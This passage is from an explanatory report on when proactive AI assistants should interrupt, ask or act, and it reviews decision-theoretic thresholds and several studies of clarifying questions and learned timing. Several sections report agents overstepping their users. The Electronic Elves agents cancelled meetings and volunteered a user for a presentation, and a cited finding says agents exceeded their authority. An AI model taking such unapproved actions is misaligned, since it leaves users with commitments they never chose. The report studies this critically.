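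The averages probably overestimate how long a single question from an assistant would keep someone from their work. They include the time people spent reading and answering the email and doing anything else before they returned to work. The times also varied enormously, so some very long absences may have raised the averages. But people in the study tended to underestimate how long they were away, which is a reason not to rely on a user's impression that a quick question does no harm.

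Two studies of programmers suggest that the end of a piece of work is a better moment than the middle. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant offered to improve their code:

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's record) | 155 | 52% | not given separately |
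| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The rows differ in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a rejected edit it offered more help to someone who had just declined it, which one participant compared to advertising. Also, a user who opens an offer doesn't necessarily accept the advice.

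*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Programmers in the study engaged with 53.3% of 398 unrequested interventions, ignored or didn't notice 34.7%, and were disrupted by 12.1%. Intervening at the boundary between tasks worked best overall, but treating every completed block of code as a boundary produced so many messages that users ignored about half of them. An assistant therefore has to recognise which boundaries matter to the user. For Maya, these probably include sending the report but not finishing a paragraph.

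The thresholds can depend on timing. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.15 while Maya is writing but only 0.05 once she has sent the report, waiting raises the value of asking from 0.81 to 0.91. The assistant should wait unless the penalty for the delay is more than 0.10, which it might be if somebody else is about to book Friday at ten.

But changing only one of the values can have a perverse effect. Suppose Maya is concentrating so hard that interrupting her lowers the value of asking by a further 0.2, to 0.61. Sending the invitation (0.68) and doing nothing (0.66) are now both worth more, so the assistant would send it without asking because she is busy. Horvitz's account avoids this by noting that an unwanted action also becomes worse when the user is deep in another task. If the value of an unwanted invitation falls from 0.2 to 0, sending is worth only 0.60 and the assistant should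 do nothing for now.

### Good thresholds with bad probabilities

Even a perfectly chosen threshold is of little use if the assistant's probabilities are unreliable. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that the user would accept an offer. It intervenes if

P(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + P(need) × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missed help. The clearer the need, the lower the probability of acceptance the assistant requires.

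Fu and colleagues first tried different thresholds on a language model without training it for the task or calibrating its probabilities. They scored each threshold with F1, which combines the share of the assistant's interventions that users wanted with the share of wanted interventions that the assistant made. Other language models judged what users would have wanted.

| Threshold | Wanted help delivered | Interventions that were false alarms | F1 |
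|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92% | 28% | 80.7 |
| Calculated from costs alone | 39% | 40% | 46.8 |
| Calculated from costs and need | 72% | 32% | 70.3 |

The fixed threshold had a clearly higher F1 score than the threshold based on costs alone (second row). F1 ignores costs, so it isn't quite the right test of a cost-based rule, but the error counts also favour the fixed threshold for most weightings of the two errors. For every 100 occasions when help was wanted, the fixed threshold missed 8 and raised about 36 false alarms, while the cost-based threshold missed 61 and raised about 26. A user would have to mind a false alarm more than five times as much as a miss to prefer the cost-based threshold. It was also the stricter of the two, yet a larger share of its interventions were false alarms, which suggests that the model's most confident guesses weren't its most reliable ones.

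After training on selected examples, the same model reached an F1 of 85.1 with the threshold that uses both costs and need, and 86.6 after the researchers also calibrated its probabilities. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that cost-based thresholds require calibrated probabilities. That is plausible, but most of the improvement came before calibration. The comparison with the fixed threshold also doesn't show how much the rule contributed, because the model changed too.

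Estimating need separately made a much larger difference. When the trained assistant considered only whether the user would accept help, 62.5% of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 25.2% when it also estimated whether the user needed help, without the final calibration. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept help that comes at a bad time. So an assistant that counts every accepted offer as proof that it was right to interrupt will interrupt too often.

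PRISM also assumes that the harm from missed help and the harm from a false alarm each stay the same throughout a task. It acknowledges that missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches, and that a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

### Where do the values come from?

The main objection to these calculations is that the values are guesses too. Nobody asked Maya whether an unwanted invitation is worth 0.2, and she would probably find the question confusing. A calculation to two decimal places can make such guesses look like measurements. The problem is worse in Gumbo, because one language model supplies both the probability and the values. If the model misreads the situation, it may overestimate both how likely Maya is to want help and how much she would value it.

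Horvitz's reply is that designers and users can set a threshold directly, without naming any values, but that the threshold then implies some. Rearranging the formula for acting or doing nothing shows what they are:

| Action threshold | Implied loss from an unwanted action, compared with the gain from a wanted one |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 3 times as large |
| 0.90 | 9 times as large |
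| 0.99 | 99 times as large |

A company that requires consent for every email, as Meta does with Muse, has in effect decided that no probability is high enough.

The reply is correct that a fixed threshold also involves judgements about value, but it doesn't show that a designer's judgements are any good, or that guessing four values is better than guessing one threshold. LookOut let users either set the values or directly choose the thresholds for asking and for acting. Choosing thresholds is easier, but setting values makes it clearer what should change when, say, an action becomes harder to undo.

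It also helps to check how wrong a value can be before the decision changes. With p at 0.6, asking is the best response for any value of an unwanted invitation from 0 to 0.52, so the guess of 0.2 doesn't have to be accurate. With p at 0.78, just below the threshold for sending, raising the value from 0.2 to 0.25 makes sending the best response. Precise values matter only near a threshold, and there the assistant can choose the response that does less harm if it is wrong.

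Designers can also try to measure the values. For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular interruption in a particular state. The expected cost of an interruption is the sum of these amounts, each weighted by the probability of its state. If Maya would pay $2 to avoid a question while concentrating and $0.20 otherwise, and the assistant is 70% sure that she is concentrating, the expected cost is 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $0.20 = $1.46.

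To recognise the states, the researchers recorded people at work for five hours each and had them label the video by how disruptive an interruption would have been (low, medium or high). A model trained on one person's recording identified the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common level. For a second person the figures were 64% and 37%. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers split the recordings into two-second pieces and chose the test pieces at random, so most of them would have had nearly identical neighbours in the training data.

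The models also did badly when applied to the other person. The first person's model was right about the second only 28% of the time, and the second person's model was right about the first 32% of the time. Both were less accurate than always guessing the most common level. Default values taken from other users may therefore suit Maya poorly, at least for interruptions.

When researchers don't know how much a user values their attention, they can report the value at which the decision would change. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* for limits on the number of questions, testing eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limits of one to three questions per task reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Averaged over the three limits,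 the reward fell by 4.7 points, from 49.4 to 44.7, and the demand on attention fell by 15.8 points, from 29.5 to 13.7, each on a scale of 100. The limits are therefore better only for users who consider a point of attention worth more than about 0.3 points of reward.

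## When should the assistant ask, and what should it ask?

To decide which questions to ask Maya, the assistant has to estimate how much each answer would improve what it does next. A limit on the number of questions doesn't distinguish those that would settle what she wants from those that would waste her time.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the improvement the assistant can expect in its next decision from having an answer. Suppose the assistant is about to reply to Tom for Maya, either accepting Friday or keeping Thursday. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the possibility that she hasn't decided, and let the assistant give 0.6 to "move" and 0.4 to "keep Thursday". A reply that matches her goal is worth 1, and one that doesn't is worth −1. The better guess is to accept Friday, which has an expected utility of

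0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If the assistant asks Maya first and she answers, it will send the right reply in either case, which is worth 1. Acting on the guess is worth only 0.2, so the value of information is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.15 for the attention the question takes, asking is still worth 0.85.

The general formula averages over the possible answers:

value of a question = sum of [P(answer) × V(belief after that answer)] − V(belief now)

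Here V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The two thresholds calculated earlier assumed a question that removes all uncertainty, while this formula also covers questions that give only partial information. Suppose the assistant asks Maya whether she needs Thursday for her report. She says yes with probability 0.6, which would raise the probability of "move" to 0.8, and no with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.3. Accepting Friday is worth 0.6 after a yes, and keeping Thursday is worth 0.4 after a no. The average is 0.52, so the question is worth 0.32 before subtracting the cost of asking. That is enough to justify asking, but much less than the 0.8 for asking her directly.

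Now suppose the two answers were equally likely and would only move the probability to 0.65 or 0.55. The assistant would accept Friday either way, so asking would have no value, because an answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

A common alternative is to ask the question that should reduce uncertainty the most, which researchers call maximising *information gain*. They usually measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the review could take place in any of four equally likely rooms, asking Maya which one she prefers removes 2 bits. Asking whether she wants to move the review removes only 0.97 bits, because there are two possibilities and one is already more likely. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the room. But if it can't book rooms, her answer won't change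 what it does, and the question leaves her 0.15 worse off.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in which an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user, but not which flight to book. Asking for the latest time the user can arrive could settle the choice.

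Information gain can still be a useful measure if it covers only the goal of the current task, since most of what an agent learns about that goal will affect its actions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. Adding this model to five different agents improved their success rate on customer-service tasks by 3.7% on average, with only 0.3 more steps per task. The method didn't need to value rooms the agent couldn't book, because the training data specified each user's goal.

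### Acting first and correcting later

Asking is not always better than guessing. Suppose Maya can correct a wrong reply by writing to Tom again, at a cost of 0.3. Accepting Friday is then worth 1 if she wants the move and 0.7 if she doesn't:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

This is slightly better than the 0.85 for asking, because Maya would lose 0.15 every time she was asked but would lose 0.3 to a correction only four times in ten.

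The calculation assumes she notices every mistake. If she notices a wrong reply with probability d and otherwise bears the full loss, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.68d, which beats asking only if d is above 0.96. Someone waiting for a result may well notice mistakes that reliably, but someone who doesn't know the assistant has replied to Tom can't.

### Assistance games and REVOIR

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant take turns acting and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The assistant starts with a belief about the goal and updates it from what the person does and says. Because the payoff depends on the person's actual goal and accounts for their time and effort, the assistant has a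 reason to ask when it is unsure and to stop when the questions become a burden.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly for ordinary conversation, because there are too many possible goals and replies. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed an approximation called REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead. In their test on ambiguous questions, it worked as follows:

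1. **Weigh the possible meanings.** A language model writes five interpretations of the user's request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.
2. **Value acting now.** The model drafts a response and scores it against each interpretation. The weighted average, minus the effort of reading the response, is the value of acting.
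3. **Value asking.** The model writes five possible questions. For each, it simulates the answer of a user who has each interpretation in mind, updates the weights, drafts a new response and scores it. The average score, minus the effort of reading the question and answering it, is the value of asking.
4. **Choose.** If the best question is worth more than acting, the program asks it and starts again with the answer. Otherwise it acts.

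If the user can correct a response, the program adds the value of a second attempt, multiplied by the probability that the user will correct the first. It estimates this probability as one minus the largest weight, which assumes that the user corrects every mistake. For Maya the estimate would be 0.4. The calculation that gave 0.88 used the same figure and the same assumption.

REVOIR measures the user's effort in words. In the main tests, an assistant's message of up to 100 words and a user's message of up to 50 counted as no effort, and the effort rose in proportion above those limits. This may be reasonable for someone already in a conversation, but a question burdens Maya mainly by interrupting her work on her report, and a five-word question interrupts her about as much as a fifty-word one.

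### What the two tests found

The first test used questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several right answers because the film has several versions. A language model with access to the intended version played the user. Another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with the lowest word limits.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
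|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a set level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Weigh information gain against cost | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| ReAct (the model reasons in text and decides for itself) | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |

A model that was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. By asking about two questions, REVOIR closed roughly a third of the gap between answering immediately and that score. Its advantage over ReAct here was that it asked about half as many questions, though ReAct scored slightly higher. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than ReAct.

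Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that only REVOIR reduced its total number of questions and corrections when the user could correct it. That was true at six of the seven word limits they tried. At the lowest limit, the one in the table, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24, although the number of questions halved.

The simulated user may also have made more corrections than a person would. When people read a sample of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected.

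Instead of asking, an assistant can sometimes give an answer that covers every interpretation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the actors from all the versions of the film, and these direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. An assistant can do this when its task is to supply information, but not when it has to choose one action, such as replying yes or no to Tom.

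In the second test, ADAPT, an agent using Llama-3.1-70B had to prepare meals in a simulated household for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The results below are for users whose profiles were available to the methods that needed training or examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 |
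| Reflection-DPO, a model trained to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 2.1 |

Two well-chosen questions did about as well as 22 indiscriminate ones. With users it had no examples of, REVOIR still satisfied 56.0% of preferences.

However, the value-of-information rule evidently also needs a good representation of what the assistant doesn't know. The version in the table gave each preference its own probability, so it could represent near certainty about the milk and uncertainty about the drinks. Another version used the same rule but gave probabilities to complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 35.0%, slightly less than ReAct.

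### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simpler approach, letting a capable model think longer about whether to ask. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers attribute this to the models spending the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether they have understood the question.

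That would fit the earlier finding that agents exceeded their authority about as often at high reasoning effort as at low. In Maya's case, the assistant might write a more graceful reply to Tom if it thought longer, but it still couldn't work out what she has decided. The test covered small and medium-sized models answering factual questions, so the largest models of late 2026 may behave differently, particularly if their developers have trained them to ask.

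### Confidence ignores the stakes

Many systems ask questions until the model's confidence reaches a set level, such as 90%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared eight months before REVOIR, compared this rule with a calculation close to the formula above. Its agent simulated the answers to several closed (e.g. yes-or-no) questions and asked the one with the highest value if that value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking.

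They illustrate the difference with two guessing games. Identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient was worth 10, with the same penalty for each question. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, and guessed correctly. The confidence rule would have continued to question 17. In the medical game, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and got it right. The researchers chose these single games as illustrations, but the results fit the earlier calculation, in which the threshold for acting without asking rose with the harm of a mistake.

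Across the two games, a flight-booking task and a shopping task, the calculation matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives' settings for each condition. But it has a weakness when questions carry a high penalty. The scores below are for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the two games combined, where a perfect result without questions would be 20.

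| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

With accurate estimates, the method should never do worse than an agent that asks nothing, because it could also choose to ask nothing. The negative score in the last row means that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated for medical diagnoses than for animals. An assistant that interrupts people at work is probably closer to the end of the table with the highest penalties for asking, where overestimates do the most harm.

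### Training a model to ask

Simulating answers before every question takes computing time, so some researchers train a model to make the choice directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains a model called CIGAsk with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and choosing what to ask.

The reward for when to ask depends on labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear. The model receives 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, -0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or asking about a clear one, and 0 for not asking about a clear one. The reward for what to ask depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

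In one case, a user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model told only to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and the user gave the year.

On a set of financial questions, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. ReAct did worse than chance, asking on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Without its reward for when to ask, CIGAsk asked on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without its reward for what to ask, its answers after a clarification were less accurate.

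Asking about 26% of clear questions is a bigger problem than it looks, because only 16% of the questions in the training data were ambiguous. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 160 ambiguous ones and 840 clear ones. CIGAsk would ask about roughly 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones, so 61% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The proportion could be higher in an inbox, where most messages need no action from the assistant.

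*CLEAT* estimates the value of asking a question by comparing outcomes, without using labels for ambiguity. From one point in a conversation, the researchers run several continuations in which the agent asks a particular question and several in which it carries on as it normally would. The difference in average results is the value of that question to that agent. A small controller learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

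A real agent may misunderstand the answer to a question and do worse than if it hadn't asked. This measure captures that harm, while the standard formula rules it out by assuming that a rational assistant can ignore free information. The value of the same question also changes as training makes the agent better at using answers or coping without them, so Huang and colleagues train the agent and the controller together.

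*CLEAT* had the best average result in all ten settings it tested, though some margins were small. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. *CLEAT* also tested using information gain to guide training instead of the measured value of a question. This did worse in all six settings compared, and in two of them it did worse than no guidance at all.

The method requires replaying the same conversation many times with the same user goal. A simulator can do this, but we can't replay Maya's Tuesday afternoon eight times to test whether a question would have helped.

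### Questions a person can answer

A question only helps if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied how a programming agent handles incomplete bug reports. The agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with the full report and 23.7% with parts of it missing. Information about the error itself seemed to matter most. People could generally answer questions about what they had observed, such as the text of an error message, but not about the program's internal state.

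Researchers trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant to the task and answerable. An agent solved 36.8% of problems with the small model's questions, the same share as with GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per problem instead of 5.1. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full problem report contained the answer, which is only a rough guide to what its writer would know.

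"Do you want to move the review, or keep Thursday?" is relevant, and Maya can answer it unless she is undecided. "Would Friday suit everybody else?" is also relevant, but the assistant can check their calendars instead. "How flexible are you about meetings?" is hard to answer, and no likely reply would tell the assistant what to write to Tom.

### How much each question brings

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents gain from the questions they choose to ask. The study removed one or two pieces of necessary or helpful information from tasks that agents could complete, or at least largely complete. Agents could then question a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table covers 100 tasks that required various software tools, with models from late 2025. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

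| Model | Success without asking | Gain from asking | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 32 points | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 32 points | 73% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 31 points | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 21 points | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column is the gain in the overall success rate divided by the total number of questions across all attempts, so the figures are small. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

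Gain per question is a poor target by itself, because an agent can score well by asking one excellent question and guessing everything else. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked readily, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, although it started higher, at 79%.

A further experiment shows that additional questions bring diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a failure, or that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions. With the executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. With the waiting user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. The gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for each of the next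 142.

The experiment also suggests a simple way to adjust an assistant's behaviour. A sentence about how busy the user was changed the number of questions considerably, without any calculation. But the agent had to guess the value of the user's time, which the study didn't measure, so the results don't show which of the two numbers of questions was better.

### When nobody has asked for help

In all of these studies, the user makes a request, and a completed task counts as a success. Maya hasn't asked for anything, so if she wants to deal with Tom herself, a question that would help her assistant finish a task has no value to her.

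The simulated users are also unusually easy to question, because they know what they want, reply at once, and have no other work to return to. REVOIR models a user who answers every question. The methods for comparing questions should carry over to unrequested help, since the formula is the same whoever starts the conversation. The measured gains probably won't carry over, because a question disrupts Maya more than it does a simulated user, and she may not reply.

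### The user who doesn't answer

Suppose Maya answers with probability r, and that the assistant acts on its guess if she doesn't. With the original payoffs and no chance of correction, asking is worth

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.2 − 0.15

When r is above 0.19, this is better than acting immediately. A low response rate is therefore only a weak argument against asking, as long as the assistant has time to wait. Deciding what to do when the wait is over is harder.

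REVOIR still gave the best or nearly the best answers when a simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." This test covers only part of the problem, because even a dismissive reply shows that the user has seen the question. Silence could mean that Maya is in a meeting, that she hasn't decided, or that she would rather not be asked.

This problem arose around 2000 with the Electronic Elves, software agents that ran day and night for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member's agent rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, offered its user as a speaker for the group's meetings, and helped order lunch. The early agents learned rules from their users' past decisions. When an agent was unsure, it asked its user, waited for a fixed time, and then acted on its own.

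Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on the system and used it themselves, and they describe the results in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after he failed to answer in time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after he failed to answer in time. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, following a rule that ignored the annoyance to everyone else.

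They solved this by having the agent plan the whole sequence before asking. A *transfer-of-control strategy* specifies who may make the decision, for how long, and what happens next if that person doesn't respond. The agent compares possible sequences by estimating how likely a reply is as time passes, how good the user's decision is likely to be compared with its own, and how much harm the delay will do as it grows. A sequence can also include a step that gives the user longer to reply, such as telling the others that a meeting will start 15 minutes late, though this inconveniences them. According to the paper, agents that planned this way didn't repeat the serious mistakes in months of daily use. The users were a small group of researchers who understood the software, so it might have gone wrong in more ways with other people.

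Maya's assistant could plan in the same way. Suppose somebody will take the Friday slot within an hour, and that Maya replies within that hour half the time. If the assistant asks, waits an hour and then acts on its guess, the plan is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.45

Alternatively, if she hasn't replied after an hour, it could mark her as busy on Friday at ten to keep the slot free, at a cost of 0.1, and wait until the next morning. If that raises the chance of a reply to 0.8 in total, the plan is worth

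0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.64

The last step of the plan depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong reply to Tom were worth −3 instead of −1, acting on the guess would be worth −0.6. In that case, the assistant should release the slot and leave Tom's email for Maya to answer.

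## Can an assistant learn one user's wishes by watching?

If Maya never answers the question about Thursday, her silence is weak evidence about when she wants to be asked. Each offer she opens or closes is evidence too. In 1999, LookOut collected new training examples from its user's email, and recent assistants try to learn from almost everything a person does on screen. Learning by watching takes less effort from Maya than answering questions, but the assistant has to interpret her reactions, and she can only react to the offers it makes.

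### How Coco learns from reactions

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when one particular person wants help. Its "Observer" is a language model that reads recent screenshots and the user's clicks and keystrokes. It writes a short description of the activity, a guess at the user's immediate goal, a reason for or against offering help, and a yes-or-no decision. If the decision is yes, a second model prepares the help.

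Coco stores the descriptions and periodically condenses them into statements about the user, using the method from General User Models (GUM). The Observer receives its latest descriptions and the most relevant statements as input for its next decision.

Coco offers help in a small pop-up with a few words and a "Help me with this" button. It counts a click as acceptance, and closing the pop-up or letting it disappear as rejection. If the user asks for help when the Observer had decided not to offer it, Coco counts that decision as a mistake.

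After a mistake, the model rewrites its description and guess to fit the corrected answer. Coco can use these corrected examples in two ways:

- **Rewriting its instructions.** The model looks at what it got wrong and proposes rules about when this user wants help. It then adds, edits or deletes rules in a list of up to 50, which becomes part of the Observer's instructions.
- **Light retraining.** Coco leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA.

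A user can read and correct the rules Coco learns, but not a model's weights. Coco's rules became more specific during the week one author used it. By day 2, it had learned to offer help when "TODO" was visible in a document. By day 5, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO and stayed silent when the author was only scrolling.

### Why a rejected assistant stops learning

An assistant that learns only from reactions to its offers can stop learning, because it gets no reaction when it makes no offer. Theorists call this kind of problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a worker who sorts apples by appearance and can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The worker learns nothing from an apple they wrongly leave untasted.

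Suppose Maya would welcome 70% of offers to handle meeting requests. The assistant estimates this share from her reactions, starting as if it had already seen one acceptance and one rejection. It makes an offer only if the estimate is at least 0.30, the lower threshold calculated earlier. If she dismisses the first two offers, which has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, chance of happening, the estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the offers stop. The assistant then gets no more reactions, so it never corrects its estimate. If it instead overestimates her interest, it keeps making offers, and her rejections bring the estimate down.

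A standard remedy is to test a random sample of the cases the learner would have skipped, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does. For Maya, the assistant would occasionally make offers it predicts she will reject.

Coco instead searches its record of past activity for missed chances to help. It looks for signs that the user repeated the same operation, got stuck, or turned to another AI tool. The model needs at least three observations as evidence. It then looks for the earliest moment when the need was apparent but Coco stayed silent, and marks that silence as a mistake.

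The search doesn't interrupt anybody, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it finds potential opportunities rather than confirmed preferences. If Maya answers five meeting requests by hand in a week, Coco may classify this as repetitive work, even though she may like writing to her colleagues herself. The search is useful mainly because it leads to new offers, and her reactions to them can correct wrong guesses.

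### Four simulated users

Shao and colleagues measured Coco's timing with F1, the score that Fu and colleagues used for PRISM. It combines *precision* (the share of offers that the user wanted) with *recall* (the share of the moments when the user wanted help that the assistant caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Maya wants help at 10 moments and the assistant makes 12 offers, 6 of them at those moments, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.55. F1 does not count the moments when the assistant correctly stays silent.

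The OSWorld-Persona benchmark is based on recordings of 108 long computer tasks. A language model played four users with different attitudes to help and labelled each moment by whether that user would want help. The researchers kept a label only if two repeat runs agreed, and people reviewed the moments when the model judged that a user would want help. This left 2,279 labels for training and 1,000 for testing.

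Without adaptation, three models had average F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.19. The better of Coco's two methods for each model raised the scores to 0.35 to 0.48. The highest score came from Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model, with rewritten instructions. The last column below, calculated from the label counts, shows what an assistant would score if it offered help at every moment.

| Simulated user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if always offering |
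|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reserved drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the two users who wanted help often. An assistant that always offered help would have had almost as high an F1 on average, and a higher one for three of the four users. But it would have made the right decision at only 35% of moments, compared with 78% for Coco. So Coco did learn something, but less than the rise in F1 suggests.

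False alarms also rose, from 5% to 25% of the moments when no help was needed. Shao and colleagues call the increase slight, but a user like Maya, who mostly wants to be left alone, would notice it. The results are least certain for such users, because the learning-oriented user wanted help at only 10 of the test moments.

Learning from examples beat a written profile. The same model scored 0.39 when the researchers gave it the exact description used to create the labels. A paragraph about Maya's preferences may therefore be a poor substitute for experience with her. But the training data apparently included the right answer for every moment, even those when the assistant would have stayed silent. If so, the benchmark doesn't test whether Coco can overcome the apple-tasting problem.

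### A week with ten people

Shao and colleagues also tested the version of Coco that rewrites its instructions by having 10 people use it for their own work for a week. They counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a dismissal or thumbs-down as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six participants started with an F1 of zero because Coco made no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six later received some they rated helpful.

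The study reports no control group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from learning. Six people started at zero, so the average was likely to go up anyway. Participants' habits could also have changed the score. If someone gives 2 thumbs-up, rejects 4 offers and makes 6 requests of their own, F1 is 0.29. If the novelty wears off and they make only 1 request, F1 rises to 0.44 even though Coco's offers are no better. The researchers note that the score also leaves out needs that nobody voiced.

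*Compass* (2026), a smaller study, tested notifications for adjusting social media feeds. The share of notifications that its eight participants rejected fell over time, but no other outcome showed a significant trend. Such a decline is hard to interpret because the notifications may have improved, or people may have stopped bothering to reject them.

### What a reaction says about a wish

Maya can refuse an offer for several reasons, including bad timing, but Coco records the same rejection in each case. In interviews before their field study, Kuo and colleagues found that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. The field study counted dismissed and ignored offers separately. After an unclear request to the AI, developers dismissed 23% of offers and ignored another 31%. Coco's rule would have counted both as rejections, for a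 total of 54%.

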